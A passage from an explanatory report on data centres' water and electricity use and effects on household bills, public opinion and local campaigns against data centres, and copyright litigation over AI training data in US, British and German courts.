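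Indirect water use matters less to that town if the power station is in another region. The developer can also cool the building with air, as Google plans to do in Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried about a nearby lake. Air cooling nearly eliminates direct water consumption but can require more electricity, which moves some of the water use and emissions to the power station. Google also pays for projects that restore water elsewhere. Trellis reports that these replaced 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of the company's freshwater consumption, which implies total consumption of about 9.9 billion gallons (37 billion litres). Such a project helps a town only if it replenishes the town's own water source.

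### Household electricity bills

The evidence on bills is the most contradictory, partly because a large new customer can raise or lower prices. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power stations and lines and sells a billion kWh. Customers then pay 10 cents per kWh towards those fixed costs. If a data centre buys another 250 million kWh and the existing equipment can supply it, this falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new equipment and shares the cost among all customers, it rises to 12 cents.

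Watten and colleagues, two of whom work for the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, estimate that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's electricity rate by 6%. Because developers may choose states with cheap power, they needed a factor that influenced where data centres went but did not otherwise affect electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947. This choice is debatable because highways also attract other industries, and the link between the highways and data centres was rather weak by the usual statistical test. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of new supply could reverse the effect.

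Two studies of individual utilities linked data centres to higher household electricity prices. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that data centres that arrived between 2010 and 2024 raised household rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). They found larger effects in states with deregulated generation and no increase at customer-owned cooperatives. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania study of 385 data centres and 42 utilities, which estimated that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per thousand kWh, about 4% of the total increase. The researchers found this effect only for data centres that rent space to others, with no discernible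 effect from the big technology companies' own sites.

A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $183 at the July 2026 average price. On that bill, the MIT estimate amounts to an increase of just under $4, the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate to an increase of $1.70, and Watten and colleagues' estimate to a saving of about $12. The studies cover different years and compare different areas, so their results do not contradict one another. A state's average price can fall while customers of one overstretched utility pay more. None of the three studies supports the claim that data centres caused most of the recent rise in American bills.

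Wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators, are more concerning. According to EconoTimes, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper estimates that data centres had raised them by 6.9% nationally by 2025 and by 15% in Northern Virginia. In the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, wholesale prices in early 2026 were 76% higher than a year before. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor that attributed up to a quarter of this increase to the data-centre boom, though some observers blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts instead. Households may feel such increases only later. A June 2026 article by the New Jersey State Policy Lab is titled "Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill? Mostly Not. Yet."

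CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest* reports a study in which lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Regulators can require data centres to pay for the equipment they need, and more than 300 organisations have joined a White House pledge to protect other customers. Anthropic has promised to cover any increases in consumer electricity prices that its sites cause. EconoTimes points out that the companies' announcements contain no before-and-after figures for household bills.

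### Is personal use trivial?

In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that chatbots are not a serious climate issue and that campaigners should concentrate on fossil-fuel power stations, driving and meat. The numbers for text support this. Over a year, twenty prompts a day use less than two litres of cooling water at Google's rate and about 80 cents' worth of electricity at 0.6 Wh each. Even if the true figures were ten times higher, giving up a chatbot would save less than skipping a few car journeys. The claim that every question to a chatbot wastes a bottle of water greatly overstates the water used by a typical short prompt today.

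Masley concedes that AI can harm local environments and that future AI will be a problem. Citing the water used by one person's prompts therefore does not answer critics who stress that the harm is concentrated locally.

The industry's growth gives critics a stronger reply. The energy behind a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, yet Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Cheaper computing encouraged the company to offer more of it and customers to use more. Hausfather thinks the small figures for chat prompts are basically right, but argues that they are increasingly out of date because so much work has moved to agents.

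Secrecy makes it hard to check how much electricity generative AI uses. In July 2026 Google was still relying on its May 2025 measurement of the median prompt, which nobody had independently verified. A median is also a poor guide to total consumption. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one agent task uses 150 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the mean is 1.74 Wh, about seven times as much. Local figures can also be hard to get. Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* describes a review of nearly 50 regulatory proceedings, many of which involved confidential agreements on how much power a data centre would use and what it would pay. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let federal agencies collect data on consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

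### How environmental messages change opinion

Few people see all these figures, so their views may depend on which ones they come across. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, IZA, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this with 2,142 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a positive message, a negative message or nothing. The positive message described how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the negative one compared AI's electricity demand with that of whole countries. Half of those who read each message were told that the information came from a scientific study or a scientist's analysis, and the other half that it came from a news article.

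Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those who read nothing gave an average of 8.5, which is slightly positive. The positive message raised the score by about 21 points and the negative message lowered it by about 29. The negative message also increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, but only by about 5 points on a similar scale. It reduced people's expected use of chatbots by 9 points and made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

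The two texts covered different subjects, as the researchers acknowledge. One was about software for buildings and the other mainly about ChatGPT and similar tools, so the experiment cannot show that bad news affects opinion more than good news. The negative text also relied on a 2023 projection that adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 TWh a year. The IEA's newer figure for all internet searches is less than 4 TWh. Participants answered immediately, for a small payment, and their views may have reverted within days. Still, a single paragraph greatly changed their opinion of AI's environmental effect, which suggests that many people do not hold that opinion firmly.

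All of the negative messages concerned total electricity use. In *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, Abel and Kalra (2026) registered an experiment with 1,400 Americans that presents two of the other claims separately. One group reads about local effects, such as water shortages near data centres, and another reads how much energy different AI tasks use. They planned to measure whether people then choose to use AI in a task and what they think of it.

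## Campaigns against data centres

In the United States, town and county officials usually decide whether a developer may build a data centre, so residents can try to stop one without first winning the national arguments about electricity, water and emissions. Hundreds of local groups are now trying to do so.

### How a local campaign works

Zoning rules set out what people may build on each piece of land, so a developer who wants to put a data centre on farmland usually has to ask for rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and then an elected council or board votes and can disagree with it. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million project in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have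 been blocked or delayed*.

Residents often hear about a project late. In September 2025 the council in Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data centre costing billions of dollars. Mike Swartz, a local campaigner, said the speed had "blindsided" residents (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Other campaigns start before there is a project to oppose. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in some places a rumour was enough to start a campaign.

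New groups typically consist of neighbours who use social media, write to officials, start petitions and speak at hearings. Fortune (2026) reported that Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data-centre business of the property company JLL, counted seven or eight recent deals in which opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put signs in people's yards. Groups also learn from one another. A residents' group from Prince William County joined conservation organisations to form the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition, partly to create a clearinghouse for information, according to Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025).

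In Peculiar, a small city in Missouri, opponents blocked a $1.5 billion data centre project within about four months. Diode Ventures had proposed the site, called Harper Road Technology Park. Residents formed a group, Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, which objected to the look of the buildings, the noise and the effect on property values. After protests in June 2024, the city's elected board of aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning committee in August. On 3 October the planning commission announced an ordinance to remove data centres from the city's zoning code. It applied from 17 October and left Diode Ventures with no lawful way to build.

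Campaigns last longer when officials side with the developer. In Warrenton, Virginia, more than 500 people came to a council meeting in 2023 about Amazon's plan for a 220,000-square-foot data centre, and nearly 130 people, including the actor Robert Duvall, spoke against it. Town staff still approved the site plan in April 2024, with 27 conditions. A local group, Citizens for Fauquier County, sued over the special permit and over emails the town had withheld. Every council member who had supported the project lost their seat, the last of them in November 2024. By March 2025 a court had halted the project for at least a year.

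Voters can sometimes act before the next election. Residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project a month later. In many places, voters can also collect signatures to put a question on the ballot. According to MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, an initiative proposes a new policy, while a referendum lets voters veto a law that officials have already passed. Organisers in Frederick County, Maryland, used a referendum petition to challenge an ordinance that had opened 2,600 acres to data centres. In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents proposed an initiative when the council was considering an $8 billion data centre on the site of a former General Motors factory. The initiative would require voters' approval for any project there costing more than $450 million, according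 to Ballotpedia (2026).

Business groups sued one city after it put a referendum on the ballot. The judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might be invalid, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Most national figures on these campaigns come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch describes its research as nonpartisan. It also sells its detailed reports (the *Q2 2025 Update* cost $2,500), so it has a commercial interest in the opposition seeming important, though this doesn't necessarily give it a reason to miscount.

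| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two totals for 2025, $152 billion and $156 billion, so the first quarter of 2026 nearly matched the whole previous year. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* attributes the surge to a "structural shift" rather than a temporary spike, but TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the number of projects fell by 40% in the second quarter. One quarter is too little to show a lasting decline.

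Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, and then by only ten in the following quarter. Many groups probably formed that winter, when state legislatures were considering hundreds of data-centre bills, but a more thorough search could also have contributed to the jump. Data Center Watch defines opposition broadly, including groups that want stricter rules or higher taxes for data centres and some that fight only the power plants or transmission lines.

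A project counts as blocked if officials refuse permission or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review disrupts the timetable while the developer is still seeking approval. A delay can be short, and the first report includes a data centre in Santa Clara, California, that won approval after five months.

A blocked project may reappear elsewhere. Data Center Watch's first report classed $18 billion of investment as blocked, $14 billion of it from a single Arizona project by the developer Tract. Tract withdrew the project in May 2024 after residents objected, then announced a similar one nearby in August with a local mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so the $14 billion stayed in the total.

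Data Center Watch looks for opposition in local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. These sources can show that people opposed a project that then ran into trouble, but not that the project would have gone ahead without the opposition. Data Center Watch cautions that regulation, power supply and market conditions also cause delays. In Wake County, North Carolina, for example, Natelli Investments withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data centre after protests and petitions, but blamed changes to the zoning rules. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that perhaps half the projects due to open in 2026 would be late, with access to electricity a big reason alongside resistance.

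Another tracker, Relae, counted 16 projects cancelled because of community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The planned investment came to $64 billion. Relae's figure covers only cancellations, so it does not show whether the total of blocked and delayed projects rose or fell after June.

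Construction continues on a large scale despite these losses. Nearly six gigawatts of data-centre capacity came online in 2025, and another five were under construction early in 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits or expressed opposition in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Other counts differ slightly, and Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a total of 45.

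The measures varied greatly in strength. Greenwood lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two Illinois measures that only expressed opposition. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Other measures changed the procedure, such as the $450 million rule that Wisconsin voters passed. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the results by describing all the successful measures as bans or halts to planned projects.

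The industry's one win was in Harwood, where voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a measure requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. The measure would not have affected the data centre already under way. The mayor, Blake Hankey, said the vote was not simply about data centres, because the rules would have covered other businesses and cost the small city too much. The result therefore does not clearly show support for data centres.

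More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney. This made them more likely to appear where opponents had already organised, so the data centres' 40 losses in 41 votes do not predict how an average American town would vote. Still, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

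Candidates who campaigned against rapid data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, though it is unclear how much the issue contributed to their victories. In the exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Ruddock cautions in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that one issue rarely decides statewide and national races. A political fund backed by AI investors and executives spent millions on the elections, with little success.

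### Moratoriums

Moratoriums give officials time to write rules. Towns and counties adopted most of the early ones. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that included a one-year halt (French, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium, by executive order. It applies to new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It can last up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

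Maine's legislature approved a moratorium on data centres earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Hannah Pingree, who won November's election for governor, wants a pause. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data-centre permits. He still lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres have about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc.

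Some governments outside the United States paused new data centres much earlier. Amsterdam stopped approving them for about a year in 2019, and Singapore paused new ones from 2019 to 2022, both largely because of pressure on land and electricity. Data Center Watch now also follows campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa, where power and water are again among the main issues, according to TechSpot.

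### Is this opposition to generative AI?

The Amsterdam and Singapore pauses and some American campaigns began before most people had heard of generative AI. On 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, neighbours in Fairfax County, Virginia, persuaded the planning commission to put off a decision on one data centre indefinitely. Residents can object to a data centre's size and noise whether or not it is used for AI.

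Surveys also point to local grievances. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 27% were in favour. When Gallup asked people in April to give their reasons in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself, so it was a minority reason even though the question described the buildings as AI data centres. However, people may not give all their reasons, and someone who dislikes AI may mention water first because a planning board is more likely to act on it.

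Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of US adults opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. (Annenberg offered a middle answer, which probably explains why its figures are lower than Gallup's.) The share who expected AI to affect the country badly was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, which is not a statistically significant change. Growing hostility to AI in general therefore cannot easily explain the 12-point rise in opposition to data centres.

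Annenberg also compared people by how much they used AI:

| AI use in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Opposition to data centres hardly falls at all, while the middle column falls steeply, which suggests that this opposition is not mainly opposition to AI. At least 31% of heavy users (60% minus 29%) opposed a local data centre without expecting AI to harm the country.

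Views of AI probably still matter to some opponents. In Annenberg's summer survey, opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and Pew's surveys since 2023 show concern about AI rising most in the same age group. Gallup, however, had found no meaningful age difference in opposition in March. People who think chatbots are useless or harmful also have less reason to put up with a data centre's noise and new power lines. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that, at a more ideological level, both the left and the right had arguments against AI and data centres.

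### The case for building

Supporters argue that data centres bring growth and tax revenue to struggling regions, as Fortune (2025) reported. Among Americans who told Gallup they would favour a local data centre, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% tax revenue. The tax argument is stronger in the long run. Construction employs many people for a few years, but a finished data centre needs few staff for its cost. But it can add billions of dollars of taxable property to a town without adding many children to its schools. President Trump has accused communities that refuse data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

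How much a community gains depends on the deal its officials make. Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost close to $3.3 billion, according to research cited by Ruddock from Good Jobs First, which monitors business subsidies. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters decided by 66% to 34% that the city must ask them before creating a special tax district worth $10 million or more, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Such districts typically use the extra tax from a development to pay for the roads and pipes it needs, so schools and other services may wait years for their share.

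The other main argument concerns the national interest. The Trump administration wants data centres built quickly so that the United States wins the AI race (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, 2026). One town's refusal makes little difference to national capacity because the developer can build elsewhere, but if most towns refuse, companies will struggle to build enough. People who want AI to develop quickly can reasonably see this as a problem that local votes cannot solve, while those who want it to slow down may welcome it.

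Some supporters of data centres question whether the opposition is genuine. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national groups opposing data centres. Experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence for this and that the opposition was organic.

### "Not in my back yard"

A more common criticism is that opponents want the benefits of data centres but expect other people to live beside them. Gallup describes most Americans as adopting a "not in my backyard" (NIMBY) attitude. Egan, writing for the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources, sees more of this attitude than hostility to technology in the campaigns, and compares them with those against fracking, wind farms and transmission lines. The best evidence for the criticism is that some heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey oppose a local site, even though their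 own requests have to run in a data centre somewhere.

People who use a service are not obliged to accept every building that provides it, on any terms. Users everywhere benefit from a data centre, while its neighbours get the noise and sometimes higher bills or dirtier air. They may reasonably ask for a different site, quieter equipment or payment. A general reluctance to live near large projects does not explain why opposition is so strong. When Gallup asked similarly worded questions about both, 71% of people opposed a data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Many people must therefore either expect more harm from data centres or see less benefit in them.

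Mahoney answers the NIMBY charge differently, writing that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour and tracing much of the current opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from xAI's site. Such groups want a say in whether companies build polluting facilities in their neighbourhoods at all. The charge usually assumes that a community is avoiding its fair share of a burden, which doesn't fit a neighbourhood that already has more than its share, though it may fit a wealthy suburb that sends a project there.

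The most direct way to test the charge of nimbyism is to ask whether opponents would accept the same project in the next county. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October 2026, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, a policy that would protect other people's towns as well as their own. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organisation NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups against unrestrained construction across the country. Their position may be costly or mistaken, but they are not asking for the data centres to be built elsewhere instead.

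## Copyright and consent in training data

Unlike residents who can fight a data centre before it is built, most writers and artists learned only afterwards that companies had trained models on their work, so much of their opposition has taken the form of lawsuits.

### What "theft" can mean

The flag at the London march called AI "the thief of everything." The word "thief" covers at least five complaints, which copyright law treats differently.

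| Complaint | Does copyright law reach it? |
|---|---|
| A company copied my work to train a model | Yes, but an exception such as fair use may allow the copying |
| The company took my work from a pirate site | Yes, though judges disagree about whether a lawful purpose can excuse it |
| The model produces near-copies of my work | Yes, and this is usually the strongest claim |
| The model imitates my style | Generally no |
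| The model competes with me for work | Not by itself, but it can count against a fair use defence |

Copyright protects particular words, notes and lines, but not ideas, methods or styles, so an illustrator known for loose watercolour foxes cannot stop other people from painting them. Human imitators have always had this freedom, but artists object that a model can imitate them thousands of times a day, and that a company copied their pictures to make this possible. Only the copying is open to legal challenge, so an artist who mainly resents the imitation may end up suing over the training.

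"Theft" is more a moral description than a legal one. The US Supreme Court decided in 1985 that unauthorised copies were not stolen goods under a federal law on stolen property, partly because a copyright owner still has the work after someone copies it. Artists who use the word usually mean that they have lost control over their work, and perhaps the income from it.

### How fair use applies to training

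Fair use is the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- The purpose of the use. It helps if the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, and it hurts if the use is commercial.
- The nature of the work. Novels and paintings get more protection than factual material.
- The amount taken. AI companies usually copy whole works, but judges can accept this if the purpose requires it. Google won a case in 2015 after scanning millions of entire books, because it used them for a search engine that showed only short extracts.
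- The effect on the market for the work.

The first and last fair use factors usually decide the case. On the first, the purpose of the use, an industry association supporting OpenAI argued that training a model means analysing works, not copying them for people to read. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replied in a court brief that training is not transformative. It relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which made it harder to claim fair use when the new work serves much the same purpose as the old one. A chatbot that answers a question about yesterday's news arguably serves the same purpose as the article it was trained on.

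Harm to the market can take three forms. A reader might get the text of a novel from a chatbot instead of buying the book, which every court would count as harm. The novelist might also lose the fee that the company would have paid for permission to train on the book. Companies call this argument circular, because they owe a fee only if the training is not fair use. The model might also help people produce so many competing novels that fewer readers find the original, even though none of the new books copies it. Lawyers call this market dilution, and American judges disagree about whether it counts.

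### The American rulings

Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) describes a February 2025 decision as the first US ruling on fair use in AI litigation. The case did not concern generative AI. Ross Intelligence, a now-closed start-up, built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing legal questions with passages from court opinions. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm FKKS, Bibas said he needed no expert to spot the similarity because he was himself "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes".

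A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. The judge stressed that Ross's program only returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Publishers can argue that a chatbot competes with them as Ross did with Westlaw, and AI companies can answer that a general chatbot has many other uses.

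Not all authors' groups welcomed the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the doctrine of merger, under which nobody can own a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea.

#### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that using books to train the company's model, Claude, was highly transformative and therefore fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But he held that it was not fair use for the company to download more than seven million copies from pirate sites and keep them in a permanent library, even though it had used some of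 them for lawful training.

The authors complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and held that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large. According to the Anthropic Copyright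 Settlement website, claimants can expect the first payments in the week of 23 November. These payments are about 70% of each award, or roughly $2,100 for a $3,000 book, and many authors have to share that money with a publisher.

The damages Anthropic risked at trial help explain why it settled. US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest sums reserved for deliberate infringement. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which excluded many foreign and self-published authors. It also compensated authors only for the piracy; under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic owed nothing to authors whose books it had bought and scanned.

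#### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same federal court. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta won, mainly because the authors presented too little evidence of harm. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that the authors had made the wrong arguments.

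Chhabria thought the right argument was market dilution. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person using a model can generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time a human writer would need. Llama would probably not reduce sales of a famous writer's novels, but large numbers of machine-written romances might keep an unknown romance writer from finding readers. Chhabria also treated Meta's downloading from pirate sites as a step towards training, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate wrong. A claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others during the downloads remained open.

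The two judges reached similar results on training but disagreed about the authors' most promising argument. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that each ruling depended on the evidence in its own case. The US Copyright Office had similarly concluded in May 2025 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

#### The New York Times v. OpenAI

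The largest pending test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein must rule on whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of news articles. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. At the minimum award of $750 per work, a complete loss could in theory cost the companies $8.1 billion.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published extracts from 20 court filings that supported fair use and accused The New York Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The filers included library and technology associations, law professors, individual writers, a musician and an investment firm. The US government also backed OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.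 The news organisations replied that OpenAI and Microsoft want to be free to copy entire articles, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It considers training ChatGPT's models likely to be fair use, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. This distinction matters to newspapers because a fetched article is usually new, and a reader who gets its contents from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site.

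Stein's decision will not settle the matter for everyone, because the losing side can appeal and other cases continue. In 2024, a judge let the main copyright claims proceed in the artists' class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Eight more AI copyright suits followed in November 2026, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026).

### Does a model contain the works it learned from?

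AI companies say that a model learns from works without storing them. The size of the models partly supports this claim. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. The version with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It is more than 400 times smaller than the text, so it can't hold all of it word for word. In the Kadrey case, experts could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

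A model can still hold some works almost completely. Each time a passage comes up in training, the model becomes more likely to produce its exact words, so a song lyric copied on thousands of websites can become easy to reproduce. An average over the whole training set is a poor measure of how much of that lyric the model holds. Courts in Britain and Germany have reached different conclusions about what this means for copyright.

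Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about the model's training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model's numerical weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about generated images that showed its watermarks. A year later Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

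One week after the High Court's decision, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had shown that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the infringing answers. It also held that Europe's copyright exception for automated text analysis did not apply, because memorising lyrics goes beyond analysing them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

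GEMA then won a case in the same court against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court prohibited Suno from generating close imitations of six well-known German songs. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, memorising them in the model, offering the model to the public, and reproducing them in its outputs. The judges compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists. They also applied the American fair use test to the training and found against Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions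 to obtain the songs.

The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the Munich judges and the High Court. They do disagree on principle, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show that the models reproduced particular songs, while Getty could not show that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs. One model can memorise a famous lyric and retain nothing recognisable of an obscure illustrator's sketch. The MP3 comparison therefore works well for songs that people can extract and poorly for most of the training data. This favours the owners of very popular works, because near-copies of those works are easiest to find.

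The European Union's highest court may soon offer guidance on AI outputs. One of its advisers suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when Gemini gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Opt-in, opt-out and the cost of asking

AI companies say an opt-in rule is unworkable because copyright covers almost every photograph, blog post and forum comment as soon as someone makes it, and most have no registered owner. Finding and contacting the owners of a billion such items would cost $1 billion, even at only one dollar per item, before any licensing fees. A large company might be able to afford that, but a university or a start-up could not, so strict licensing might strengthen the companies that critics most distrust.

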